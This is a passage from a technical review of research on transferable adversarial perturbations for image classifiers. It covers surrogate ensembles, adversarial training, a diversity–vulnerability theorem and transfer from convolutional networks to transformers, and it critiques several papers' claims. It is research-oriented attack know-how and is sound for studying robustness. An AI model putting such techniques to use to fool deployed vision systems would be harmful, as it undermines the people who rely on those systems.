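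Hwang and colleagues found that the choice of attack hardly mattered: scores from their own attack and from AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98. But they checked this on eight different architectures, all trained on ImageNet, so they could not tell whether an attack's scores depend more on shared training data than on shared design.

CW-EOT may be the better guide to UAPs, because its perturbations have to keep working when an image changes slightly, and a UAP has to keep working on entirely different images. If the comparison holds, UAPs should transfer less well to a network trained on data that the surrogates were not trained on. Most of the UAP experiments described so far could not have shown this, because their surrogates and targets were all trained on ImageNet. However, Mamede and colleagues did not test UAPs, and they trained each detector only once, so chance differences between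 training runs may have affected individual results.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats an architecture as a distribution over networks that share a design but have different weights. Its image-specific attack uses surrogates with different architectures and, within each architecture, different weights.

### Surrogates with adversarial training

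Adversarial training changes transfer more than most other training choices. Hwang and colleagues measured an average SAT of 3.15, or about 23%, between five adversarially trained ResNet-18s on small colour photographs. They took this to mean that different kinds of adversarial training make networks about as different as other changes of training regime do. But the score assumes that a perturbation nearly always fools the network it was computed on, which adversarial training is meant to prevent, so a low score between two robust networks may only show that both are hard to fool.

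Awad and colleagues studied adversarial training on a larger scale. They trained an ordinary version and an adversarially trained, or robust, version of each surrogate and target. Perturbations from ordinary surrogates lowered the average accuracy of ordinary targets from 78.3% on clean images to 32.9%, and those from robust surrogates lowered it to 26.6%. The gap was far wider against robust targets, where ordinary surrogates lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 48.1% and robust ones lowered it to 13.2%.

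Robust surrogates did not help everywhere. The next table shows the accuracy of ordinary targets, in percent.

| Surrogate → target | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-201 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 → EfficientNet-B7 | 14.4 | 22.9 |
| ViT-Tiny → ViT-Base | 33.9 | 39.5 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-152 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ViT-Base | 53.1 | 34.6 |
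| MobileNetV2 → ViT-Base | 60.4 | 40.0 |
| ViT-Tiny → DenseNet-201 | 34.3 | 24.5 |

The robust surrogate was better in 27 of the 32 combinations with ordinary targets. Of the five exceptions, three are the within-family pairs at the top of the table, and a fourth is EfficientNet-B0 against MobileNetV3-Large, which have similar designs. A perturbation made with an ordinary surrogate seems to rely on details that the surrogate shares with closely related networks. Adversarial training removes some of these details, so the perturbation then relies on features that more distant networks also use.

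Awad and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In one of their examples, a robust DenseNet-121 responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responds mostly to feathers and background. A few such pictures help illustrate the explanation but are not enough evidence to establish it.

Adversarial training narrowed the transfer gap between convolutional networks and transformers but did not close it. Perturbations made with robust convolutional surrogates reduced average accuracy to 9.0% on other robust convolutional networks, but only to 19.3% on the robust ViT-Base. Perturbations made with robust ViT-Tiny showed the reverse pattern, reducing accuracy to 6.9% on ViT-Base and 23.8% on the convolutional networks.

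The strength of adversarial training may matter too. Awad and colleagues trained with perturbations of 2/255, an eighth of the budget they later used for attacks. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies why such mild adversarial training produces good surrogates. It attributes this to a trade-off between how smoothly the surrogate's output changes with the image and how closely its gradient matches the target's, both of which help transfer.

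*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no link between robustness and transfer, but its test could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers ranked 68 defended networks by robustness and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. With about ten networks, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 to be statistically significant, and theirs lay between −0.5 and 0.5. A straight-line correlation could also be near zero despite a strong effect if a little robustness helps transfer and a lot hurts it, as a trade-off would suggest.

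### Similarity inside the networks

An attacker would save effort if an independent measure of network similarity could predict transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested centred kernel alignment on 20 convolutional networks and found no consistent link with transfer. The networks included several depths each of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. To compute centred kernel alignment, they gave two networks the same images and compared which images produced similar activations in each layer. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none.

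This may be partly because their scores hardly varied, with all pairs between 0.32 and 0.57. A more serious problem is that they never define success for a transferred attack, and their figures are the opposite of what you would expect. The iterated gradient attack supposedly succeeded on 75% of images when it had to make the network predict a chosen class, but on only 46% when any wrong class would do, although the second task is easier. The Carlini–Wagner attacks, which make very small changes, were among the most successful at 92% to 93%, whereas one of these attacks transferred worst in Su and colleagues' tests. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, two of the least accurate networks, appeared the hardest to fool.

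All of this would make sense if the figures were the share of images the target still classified correctly. Klause and Bunzel's finding that larger networks are more vulnerable to transferred attacks would then also be reversed.

A decision tree could predict the results of some attacks closely. For targeted attacks that use no gradients, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual result. However, the tree was given the number of layers in each network as well as the similarity score. Layer counts identify many of the 20 networks, so the tree could have learned how each target usually performs without using similarity.

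## Attack strength against diversity: a theorem and 54 small networks

Perturbations transfer less well between networks that differ in design and training. An attacker might therefore want surrogates that differ as much as possible, because a perturbation that fools them all would rely on weaknesses many networks share. But the more the surrogates differ, the harder it is to fool them all. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to express this conflict in a formula. Their theory concerns image-specific perturbations.

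### The gap to the best possible perturbation

Yao and colleagues treat the networks that a perturbation might meet as a population and each network as a random draw from it. For a perturbed image x, let L(x) be the expected loss of a network drawn from this population. A perturbation that fools many networks has a high L(x). Let x* be the perturbed image with the highest expected loss that the budget allows. The transferability error of x is how far it falls short:

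TE(x) = L(x*) − L(x)

The error is never negative, and it is zero only if x transfers as well as any allowed perturbation could. An attacker cannot compute L(x), because it covers networks the attacker has never seen. Attackers usually use the average loss over N surrogates instead.

For squared loss, L(x) splits into two parts. Suppose there are two classes with labels +1 and −1, and a network's output f is a number. Let y be the correct label and m the average output over the population. Then f − y = (f − m) + (m − y). Squaring this gives a cross term, 2(f − m)(m − y), which averages to zero because f averages to m. What remains is:

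L(x) = (m − y)² + Var(f)

TE(x) = L(x*) − (m − y)² − Var(f)

Yao and colleagues call (m − y)², the loss of the average prediction, "vulnerability" and the variance "diversity". L(x*) is constant, so raising either term lowers the error, and they advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

The table below works through the terms for four networks with a correct label of +1, where each network answers either +1 or −1.

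| Networks fooled | Average prediction | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If all four networks answer −1, vulnerability is 4 and diversity is 0. If one still answers +1, vulnerability is 2.25 and diversity is 0.75, so the total drops from 4 to 3. Complete success leaves no diversity, so diversity in this sense is not a goal in itself. It is also a poor guide to progress, because it is the same whether one network is fooled or three.

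### Prediction variance and architectural diversity

This kind of diversity differs from architectural diversity. An attacker fixes the architectures before the attack starts, but the variance changes with every step. Four networks with very different designs have no variance once the perturbation has completely fooled them all. On a difficult image, however, it may fool only two of four ResNet-50s that differ only in their starting weights.

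The theorem doesn't show that diverse surrogates help, either. Its variance is over the whole population, which stays the same whichever surrogates the attacker picks. Yao and colleagues also prove a version for the surrogates alone, but that only splits the surrogates' average loss. Neither version connects disagreement among the surrogates to the loss on a target. The choice of surrogates matters only because it changes the perturbation, and the formula doesn't predict which choice produces a better one.

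In the table, outputs stop at −1 and +1, but real logits have no such limits, so a single network can produce most of the variance. Suppose the four networks output −1, −1, −1 and −5. All four are wrong, as in the last row, but vulnerability is now 9, diversity is 3 and the average loss is 12. The loss has tripled, although no more networks are fooled. For more than two classes, Yao and colleagues measure diversity as the variance of the correct class's logit, so networks with large logits affect it more. VGG-16's large logits dominated Weng and colleagues' equal-weight ensemble. That ensemble would probably score as very diverse, yet it transferred less well than the balanced version.

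Yao and colleagues extend the decomposition to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals cross-entropy when the label is a single class. (Their statement of the result has the two arguments of the divergence in the wrong order, but the proof has them right.) Here the combined prediction is a normalised geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities, which is the same as averaging their logits and then applying the softmax. The result is:

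average of the losses = loss of the averaged logits + average divergence of the surrogates from the combined prediction

Diversity therefore equals the average of the surrogates' losses minus the loss of their averaged logits. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, it was 1.07 − 0.31 = 0.76. Of these two standard ways to combine surrogates, only averaging losses rewards the attacker for diversity.

Dong and colleagues found that averaging losses worked worse for image-specific attacks, and Weng and colleagues' results for UAPs were mixed. If diversity were valuable in itself, averaging losses should have worked better in both cases.

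The decomposition itself is much older than research on ensemble attacks. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace it to a 1994 result by Krogh and Vedelsby about ensembles that average their members' predictions:

ensemble's loss = average loss of the members − disagreement among them

This is the same equation, rearranged for someone who wants accurate predictions. Disagreement helps because the members' errors partly cancel. But Wood and colleagues argue against "maximising diversity", because making the members disagree more also changes their accuracy.

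Experiments on ordinary classification support this warning. Abe (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging disagreement often made large networks perform worse, while discouraging it often did no harm. In a comparison of over 1,000 ensembles, using higher-capacity networks helped far more than mixing architectures or training methods. These experiments measured how well ensembles classify rather than how well attacks transfer, but Yao and colleagues cite them as part of the motivation for their definition.

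### An upper bound on the error

The decomposition does not show how close an attacker can expect to get to the best perturbation. Yao and colleagues address this with an upper bound, which they derive in two steps. They first show that the transferability error is at most twice the largest gap, over all inputs, between the average loss on the surrogates and the expected loss in the population. They then limit this gap. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the surrogates:

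TE ≤ 4R + √( (18γβ² / N) · ln( 2^(2 + 1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ ) )

Here β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1).

R is a form of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory. For each way to assign plus and minus signs to the surrogates, R measures how well the best input combines a high loss on the plus networks with a low loss on the minus networks, then averages the results over all assignments. A high R means that inputs can exploit the quirks of almost any subset of the surrogates, so success on the surrogates is weak evidence of success on other networks. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues prove an upper bound on R that falls as 1/√N and grows with the networks' depth and the size of their weights.

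H is a Hellinger integral that compares the joint distribution of the surrogates' parameters with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It equals 1 for independent surrogates and grows as they become more dependent. Standard learning theory assumes independent samples, which is doubtful for networks trained on similar tasks, so Yao and colleagues use a recent result that allows dependence.

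The bound tightens with more surrogates, less dependence between them and lower complexity, but it is far too loose to predict how well a real attack will transfer. With independent surrogates, α = 2 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 13β/√N. For 18 surrogates, the largest number in the experiments, that is about 3.1β. No loss exceeds β, so the error cannot either, and the bound gives no further information. The square-root term alone falls below β only with more than 170 independent surrogates, or about 90 with the most favourable α.

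Their worked example of dependence also seems to be wrong. In it, only some of the N networks are distinct, and the rest are random copies of them. Their formula implies that the dependence term vanishes for large N if the number of distinct networks grows slowly, for instance as the logarithm of N. In the extreme case, many copies of one network would represent the population perfectly, even though they carry no more information than a single copy. For N identical copies, each with t possible settings of its parameters, H is t^(N − 1) when α = 2. The logarithm of H then grows in proportion to N, which cancels the division by N, so adding copies does not make the term vanish. The theorem itself still holds.

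### One population for surrogates and targets

The bound assumes that the surrogates and the target come from the same population, so it leaves out most of the problem of transfer between architectures. Suppose an attacker trains many ResNet-50s from separate random starting weights. They are independent draws from the population of ResNet-50s, and H measures only whether the surrogates are independent of each other, not whether they resemble the target. H is therefore 1, its best possible value, but the bound applies only to other ResNet-50s.

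The bound requires surrogates and targets to come from the same distribution. Yao and colleagues write that it extends to cases where the distributions differ, but their extension still draws both from one redefined population, such as all networks with a low error rate. The bound does not cover an attack that uses only convolutional networks against a transformer, because those surrogates are not drawn at random from all accurate networks.

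*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) gives an upper bound on the target's loss, where a lower loss means a stronger attack. The bound is the sum of three terms: the surrogate's loss, a measure of how sharply that loss changes near the perturbed image, and the largest difference between the two networks' losses in that neighbourhood. Including this difference makes the bound more realistic, but an attacker can't compute it without access to the target.

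A further result applies when the target behaves like a different mixture of the surrogates. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), a paper on attacking models that process both images and text, considers a perturbation with average score μ and standard deviation σ across the surrogate conditions. If the conditions are reweighted by no more than an amount κ, the new average score is at least:

μ − √κ · σ

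The amount κ is the average squared change in the weights, relative to their original values. Variance weakens the guarantee in this formula but reduces the error in Yao and colleagues' formula, because the two results hold different quantities fixed. For a given average *prediction*, more variance means a higher average loss, while for a given average *loss*, it means that the attack's success depends more on which networks it is used against.

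The table row with three fooled networks shows the second effect. The losses are 4, 4, 4 and 0, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73. If the target resembles a mixture in which the resistant network has a weight of 40% instead of 25%, the expected loss drops to 2.4, the lower limit in the formula. A perturbation with a loss of 3 on every network would still have an expected loss of 3. Other things being equal, an attacker facing an unknown target should therefore prefer a perturbation that works equally well on every network. Min-max weights are based on the same reasoning.

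This guarantee also depends on the target, because it assumes that some fixed reweighting of the surrogates approximates the target's score for all the perturbations compared. According to the paper, a high centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure that Klause and Bunzel tested, does not show that such a reweighting exists.

### Experiments with 54 networks

Yao and colleagues tested their theory on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They used six network designs, which were fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers and convolutional networks with one to three convolutional layers. They trained each design with every combination of three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, which gave 54 networks. The target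 was a separately trained ResNet-18.

They first ran a 20-step attack with momentum and recorded the success rate, loss and variance at each step. The success rate and loss rose steadily on all three datasets. The variance, which was only about a tenth of the loss, rose and then fell on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it kept rising for the fully connected networks, but for the convolutional networks it fell with weak weight decay and rose with strong weight decay.

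Yao and colleagues connect these changes to the networks' complexity and to research on how variance depends on network width. The table above suggests a simpler explanation for the rise and fall. When an attack starts to work, it fools some networks before others, so the networks disagree more. Once it has fooled most of them, they begin to agree on wrong answers.

The second experiment used larger ensembles, with up to 18 surrogates. The success rate increased on all three datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, vulnerability and diversity also increased. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell, but it was about a hundred times smaller than vulnerability, so it had almost no effect on the total.

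This result is hard to interpret because the fully connected surrogates were added before the convolutional ones. The target was also convolutional, so the later surrogates were closer to it in design. The higher success rate could come from having surrogates that were more numerous, more varied or more similar to the target. Adding them in random order would have helped to separate these explanations.

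The experiments can only show how large the decomposition's two terms are. They cannot confirm the decomposition itself, because it is an algebraic identity that holds for any set of numbers. The ResNet-18 is also outside the population of small networks that the surrogates came from, so its results do not test the bound under the bound's assumptions.

#### Simpler surrogates

Yao and colleagues tested the advice about complexity separately. They capped the size of each surrogate network's weights and measured how accurately networks classified the attacked images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Average accuracy was 92.1% with the tightest cap, 0.1, fell to 77.9% with a cap of 1.0, and rose to 80.5% with a cap of 5.0. Making surrogates too simple weakened the attack about five times as much as leaving them too complex. The bound becomes tighter as the weights shrink, but very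 small weights prevent a network from learning anything useful to an attacker.

They also further trained three ImageNet surrogates (VGG-16, Inception v3 and Visformer, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer) with a loss that produces sparser outputs and smaller weights. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on the five targets that were not surrogates: ResNet-50, MobileNetV2, ViT-B, PiT-B and Swin-T.

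| Attack | Original surrogates | Adjusted surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| Reduced gradient variance | 58.0 | 59.9 |
| Transforming parts of the image | 91.9 | 93.2 |

The adjustment added between one and two points. The extra training could account for some of this, since Yao and colleagues do not report a comparison with surrogates given the same training with an ordinary loss. Changing the attack to transform parts of the image at each step had a much larger effect, raising the success rate by about 32 points over momentum alone.

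### What remains of the trade-off

According to Yao and colleagues, an attacker cannot maximise vulnerability and diversity at the same time. This holds for the best possible attack in the table, where complete success leaves no variance. Up to the halfway point, however, the two terms rise together, as they did when the ensembles grew on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. And when variance is a tenth or a hundredth of the loss, an attacker gains little by trading one for the other. In these experiments, nearly all of the increase in the total came from making the average prediction worse.

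Yao and colleagues use the trade-off to explain why some researchers try to increase diversity while others try to reduce it. But the two groups often mean different things by diversity. Those who increase it usually add or modify surrogates, while those who reduce it usually make the surrogates' gradients agree better during the attack. An attacker can do both by choosing varied networks and then looking for directions that work on all of them. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that attacks tend to transfer better when they combine diverse ensembles with control over the shape of the loss.

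There is stronger evidence for using more surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that introduced probability averaging, tested this in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They drew ensembles of 1 to 64 networks at random from a pool of 64, including AlexNet, VGGs, ResNets and vision transformers, and ran targeted image-specific attacks with a budget of 8/255 on 100 images. The targets were Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts. For an ensemble of T surrogates, the success rate roughly followed

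success rate = a · log T + C

so each doubling of the ensemble added about the same number of percentage points. The slope a depended on the target's architecture. Results for small ensembles varied widely with the choice of networks, which is a reason to distrust conclusions from a single set of three or four surrogates.

Liu and colleagues also present a theorem, which assumes independent surrogates from one distribution, but they acknowledge that their networks do not strictly meet this assumption. They report that the targets' loss falls exponentially with the number of surrogates, much faster than bounds such as Yao and colleagues' would require. Because they drew the ensembles at random, larger ones usually contained more architecture families. Their results therefore support large mixed ensembles but do not separate the effect of size from that of variety.

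More surrogates also create more conflict between gradients. When Liu and colleagues averaged the gradients of up to 30 networks with an ordinary momentum attack, the average shrank towards zero and the optimisation stalled. Methods that reduce the conflict avoided this, and only they showed the steady gain with each doubling, while the momentum attack improved more slowly. Reducing gradient variance gave no advantage with Yao and colleagues' three ImageNet surrogates, so the problem may become serious only in large ensembles.

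### When one pattern must serve every image

For a UAP v, the loss is an average over images as well as networks. Yao and colleagues' decomposition still holds on each image, and averaging it gives:

L(v) = average over images of (m − y)² + average over images of Var(f)

The two terms are now less informative about how well the attack works. Suppose two networks classify two images, both with a correct label of +1. One pattern fools both networks on the first image and neither on the second. Another fools network A on both images and never fools network B. Both patterns have an average loss of 2 and succeed on half of the network-image pairs, but the first has a diversity of 0 and the second a diversity of 1. For a single image, zero variance in the table meant that all the networks were right or all were wrong. For a UAP, it can also mean that the pattern works on some images and fails completely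 on others. To improve, the first pattern would have to work on more images and the second on more networks.

In theory, sharing one pattern across all images helps by limiting how closely UAPs can fit the surrogates. The complexity R is based on the best input for each random assignment of signs, and an attacker who must use one pattern has fewer options than one who can choose a perturbation for each image, so R is no larger for UAPs. In practice, UAPs can still fit the surrogates closely, as their poor transfer between architecture families shows.

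A UAP also has to generalise beyond the images used to compute it. *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) analyses this. It defines a "transferability gap" as the expected difference between the UAP's average loss on the images used to compute it and its expected loss on new images. When the attacker has the target network itself, the gap measures only generalisation to new images. The original UAPs generalised more easily to new images than to unrelated networks.

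Jin and colleagues prove that this gap is at most the expected instability of the algorithm. Instability is how much the pattern changes, after clipping, when one of the images used to compute it is replaced. If no single image has much influence on the pattern, it should work about as well on new images as on those used to compute it.

A small gap doesn't mean that the attack is strong, however. A blank pattern is perfectly stable and has no gap, but it fools no network. Jin and colleagues argue that clipping can push UAPs towards a blank pattern. A white pixel cannot become brighter, and a black one cannot become darker. They prove that if the algorithm clips the pattern itself to fit each image in turn, and the pattern converges, it must end up within the limits of every image. Where one image has a black pixel and another has a white one in the same place, the pattern must be zero.

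Not all UAP algorithms work this way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method trims the pattern to the budget, not to the valid range of each image, and its patterns were clearly not blank. An algorithm can also clip the sum of image and pattern without changing the pattern it carries forward.

To avoid the problem, Jin and colleagues fix one range of allowed changes for each pixel value by averaging the limits over all images. For example, if the budget is 10 grey levels and a pixel is black in half the images and mid-grey in the rest, the black pixels allow changes from 0 to +10 and the grey ones from −10 to +10, so the fixed range is −5 to +10. Some images will still need clipping, but they prove that the chance of having to clip one pixel value by at least r is at most e^(−2r²/ε²), where ε is the budget.

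They then state the same limit for the whole pattern, which can't be right in general. If every photograph has one white pixel, whose position varies between photographs, the fixed range allows a pattern that raises almost every pixel by nearly the full budget. That pattern needs clipping by nearly the full budget somewhere on every photograph, but the formula gives this a probability of only about 14%.

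Their algorithm also adds random noise at each step. They derive an upper bound on its instability that falls exponentially at first, then rises with the square root of the number of steps until it reaches a constant. That constant is at least as large as the largest difference the budget allows between any two patterns, so the bound is informative only for a limited number of steps.

The theory involves different networks only when the attacker trains a substitute model to approximate the target. Jin and colleagues show that using the substitute increases the gap by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two models' parameters. This distance is the smallest average change that would turn one distribution of parameter values into the other. The result assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture and gives the substitute the same one. It does not cover transfer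 between architectures, such as from a VGG to a ResNet, because their parameters do not correspond and the distance between them is undefined.

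## Convolutional ensembles against transformers and defended networks

Yao and colleagues' bound does not cover an attacker who has only convolutional networks and faces a transformer, so how well such an attack works has to be measured experimentally. Nearly all of the experiments use image-specific perturbations.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran a large collection of published transfer attacks under the same conditions. The ensemble attacks used four convolutional networks as surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception v3 and MobileNet-v2). The targets included four networks with attention layers (ViT, PiT, Swin and Visformer) and five defences. Every attack used 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps, usually with momentum.

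The plain average of the four surrogates fooled each surrogate on at least 99.4% of images. The table shows the success rates on the transformers, in percent. The last column is calculated from the other four.

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Swin | Visformer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 14.5 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 26.2 | 22.8 |
| Plain average of four | 32.2 | 52.6 | 65.3 | 67.5 | 54.4 |
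| SVRE | 31.5 | 49.7 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 54.2 |
| AdaEA | 32.1 | 51.4 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 54.1 |
| SMER | 33.0 | 51.8 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 55.3 |
| CWA | 23.9 | 35.7 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 39.7 |
| LGV | 28.0 | 35.8 | 55.9 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| MBA | 53.7 | 60.7 | 82.1 | 87.3 | 71.0 |

Adding three more convolutional networks to ResNet-50 more than doubled the success rate on every transformer, so an ensemble can help against a design that none of its members has. The drop from nearly 100% on the convolutional networks to 54.4% on the transformers mixes the effect of being held out with the effect of being a transformer, because all the undefended convolutional networks were surrogates. The results for ResNet-50 alone separate the two effects, because the other three convolutional networks were then held out as well. The perturbation made with ResNet-50 fooled those three on 49.6% of images on average and the transformers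 on 22.8%.

SVRE and AdaEA are the variance-reducing and adaptive-weight methods described earlier. SMER attacks the surrogates one at a time in random order and learns their weights, while CWA looks for perturbations in flat regions of the loss that the surrogates share. Averaged over all 13 networks and defences, only AdaEA beat the plain average, by 67.1% to 66.8%. SVRE scored 66.2%, SMER 65.3% and CWA 59.7%. These results don't support Wang, Ge and colleagues' conclusion that "simple equal-weight averaging is suboptimal" and that all four methods beat it. The four methods probably gained little or nothing because the plain average already fooled every surrogate, so none needed more weight.

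MBA was the only method with a clear advantage. It fine-tunes a surrogate once, then samples many versions of it with slightly different weights. LGV also collects versions of a network, by training it further at a high learning rate, but it did worse than the plain average. Ghost Networks, which randomly disables parts of a surrogate, did worse still. It fooled VGG-16 on only 77.4% of images, which is oddly low for a surrogate, so this attack may have used ResNet-50 alone. Varying the weights can therefore help more than a cleverer way of combining fixed networks, but the benefit depends on how the attacker varies them.

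### Why some transformers are easier to fool

ViT was the hardest of the four transformers to fool and is also the least like a convolutional network. It keeps the same grid of patches throughout and doesn't limit how far attention reaches. PiT shrinks its grid of patches between stages, as convolutional networks do. Swin does too, and it limits attention to small windows, so its early layers process only local detail. Visformer combines convolutions with attention. A perturbation that disrupts local texture should therefore transfer better to Swin and Visformer than to ViT. This is consistent with Hwang and colleagues' finding that Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T belong to the same cluster.

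Similarity to convolutional networks can't explain the whole ranking, though. If it did, an attack computed on ViT would work best on PiT and worst on Visformer. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested ten attacks designed for a ViT surrogate, and nine of them succeeded least often on PiT, more often on Visformer and most often on Swin. PiT seems harder to fool than the other two whatever the surrogate.

A second set of measurements supports the explanation for Visformer but not for Swin. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* reports that SMER, with only convolutional surrogates and a budget of 8/255, fooled ViT-B on 5.5% of images, Swin-B on 7.7%, PiT-B on 9.1% and Visformer on 14.8%. Swin comes in several sizes, which may explain why it ranks lower here. TNT-S, which nests a small transformer inside each patch, was the easiest to fool, at 18.1%.

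Hybrids are not always easy targets either. The same paper reports attacks on six hybrids from the Twins and CoaT families, using an ensemble of two convolutional networks and two transformers. The plain average with momentum fooled the hybrids on 34.3% of images, nine other targets that the paper groups as transformers (including Visformer) on 39.3%, and convolutional networks on 46.3%.

The researchers also tested whether the two kinds of network rely on different parts of an image. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the areas that mattered most to ResNet-18's prediction with noise. Accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks but by less than 10% for transformers. This fits the idea that much of a perturbation made on a convolutional network targets areas a transformer can do without. But transformers may just tolerate missing areas better. Repeating the test with the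 areas that matter most to a transformer would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

### Changing the share of transformers

An obvious remedy is to include transformers among the surrogates. The non-attention paper tested this with four-model ensembles, using both its own method (NAMEA) and several rivals. The targets were nine transformers and eight convolutional networks, and the attacks used a budget of 8/255 without momentum. The one-transformer ensemble consisted of ResNet-18, Inception v3, BiT-101 (a large ResNet variant) and DeiT-T. Replacing BiT-101 with ViT-T gave the second ensemble, and replacing Inception v3 with Swin-T gave the third. The table shows average success rates in percent on transformers (T) and convolutional networks (C).

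| Transformers among four surrogates | NAMEA, T | NAMEA, C | SMER, T | SMER, C | AdaEA, T | AdaEA, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 34.3 | 54.1 | 24.3 | 41.1 | 25.1 | 45.0 |
| Two | 46.7 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 38.7 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Three | 52.1 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 39.4 | 38.7 | 41.6 |

At this fixed size, using more transformers helps attacks on transformers more than it hurts attacks on convolutional networks. Going from one transformer to three, NAMEA gained 17.8 points on transformers and lost 5.7 on convolutional networks, while SMER gained 16.7 and lost 1.7. An attacker who doesn't know the target's type should therefore use three transformers.

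Part of the gain comes from using a surrogate from the same model family as a target. Adding Swin-T, the third transformer, to the third ensemble raised NAMEA's success on the target Swin-B from 21.8% to 56.1%, but raised its average on the other eight transformers only from 49.8% to 51.6%. The first exchange, which added the second transformer, was more broadly useful, raising the average on those eight from about 36% to 49.8%. The losses may have a similar cause, since BiT-101 is related to one of the convolutional targets.

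Ensembles of only convolutional networks or only transformers did much worse on the other type. With only convolutional surrogates, NAMEA fooled transformers on 13.4% of images and convolutional networks on 41.8%. An ensemble of ResNet-18, Inception v3 and DeiT-T fooled convolutional networks on 43.3%, so leaving out transformers brought no advantage even on convolutional targets. With only transformers as surrogates, NAMEA reached 41.1% on transformers and 26.6% on convolutional networks. The paper describes this as "no stark difference", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14.5 points. Its broader claim that perturbations from transformers transfer better has more support, since they fooled the other type about twice as often as perturbations from convolutional networks did.

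Single surrogates show the same asymmetry. According to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, perturbations from ViT-B/16 fooled Inception v3 significantly more often than perturbations from Inception v3 fooled ViT-B/16, with every attack method tested. Transformer surrogates also did better than convolutional ones against MLP-Mixer and ResMLP.

### Mixing distant features in a convolutional surrogate

An attacker can also alter a convolutional surrogate to make it behave more like a transformer. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, started from the idea that attacks made on convolutional networks transfer poorly because the early layers only process small areas at a time. Their method adds a step between two layers of the surrogate. At each iteration of the attack, this step rearranges the values within some of the feature maps,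 the grids of numbers that one layer passes to the next, so the next layer combines values from places it would not normally combine. The rearrangement needs no training and almost no extra computing time.

They tried two versions on ResNet-50. One works late in the network and randomly shuffles positions across the whole map, on about 6% of the channels on average. The other works early in the network and is applied with a probability of one half at each iteration. It swaps each value in 60% of the channels with one of its four neighbours. The table gives average success rates for 5,000 images at a budget of 8/255, calculated from their results for each target.

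| Attack on ResNet-50 | Seven convolutional networks | Four transformers | Three MLP networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated steps only | 34.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| With random shuffling | 50.1 | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| With neighbour swaps | 60.4 | 25.5 | 30.8 |

Wu and Luo report average gains of 8 to 26 points on transformers and MLP networks. Their tables, which also include combinations of the method with momentum and two kinds of image transformation, show gains of 7.9 to 23.7 points on individual targets. That is a large improvement for so little extra work, but three quarters of the perturbed images still failed to fool a transformer.

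Their explanation is doubtful. Shuffling the whole map helped less than swapping neighbours, though it should have helped more if the benefit came from mixing distant features. Neighbour swaps also raised success more on other convolutional networks (26 points) than on transformers (21). Wu and Luo also suggest another reason, which fits these results better. The swaps change at every iteration, so the attack is in effect computed on a slightly different network each time and can't overfit to one. Random shuffling late in the network may work less well because it destroys too much of the image's structure. Wu and Luo did not apply the method to an ensemble.

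### Ensembles made only of transformers

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* uses four surrogates: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a version of DeiT-B. Its main step makes three altered versions of each surrogate. The first randomly drops some attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention layer. The second randomly rescales the attention scores, and the third mixes shuffled features into the network's fully connected blocks. The researchers choose how strongly to alter a surrogate by testing whether perturbations from the altered version fool the other three surrogates.

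At a budget of 16/255 with momentum, the plain average of the unaltered surrogates fooled four ordinary held-out transformers on 73.6% of images and four ordinary convolutional networks on 63.6%. The full method raised these rates to 99.1% and 94.6%. The attacks therefore transferred somewhat less well from transformers to convolutional networks than to other transformers, but the full method narrowed the gap from 10 percentage points to 4.5.

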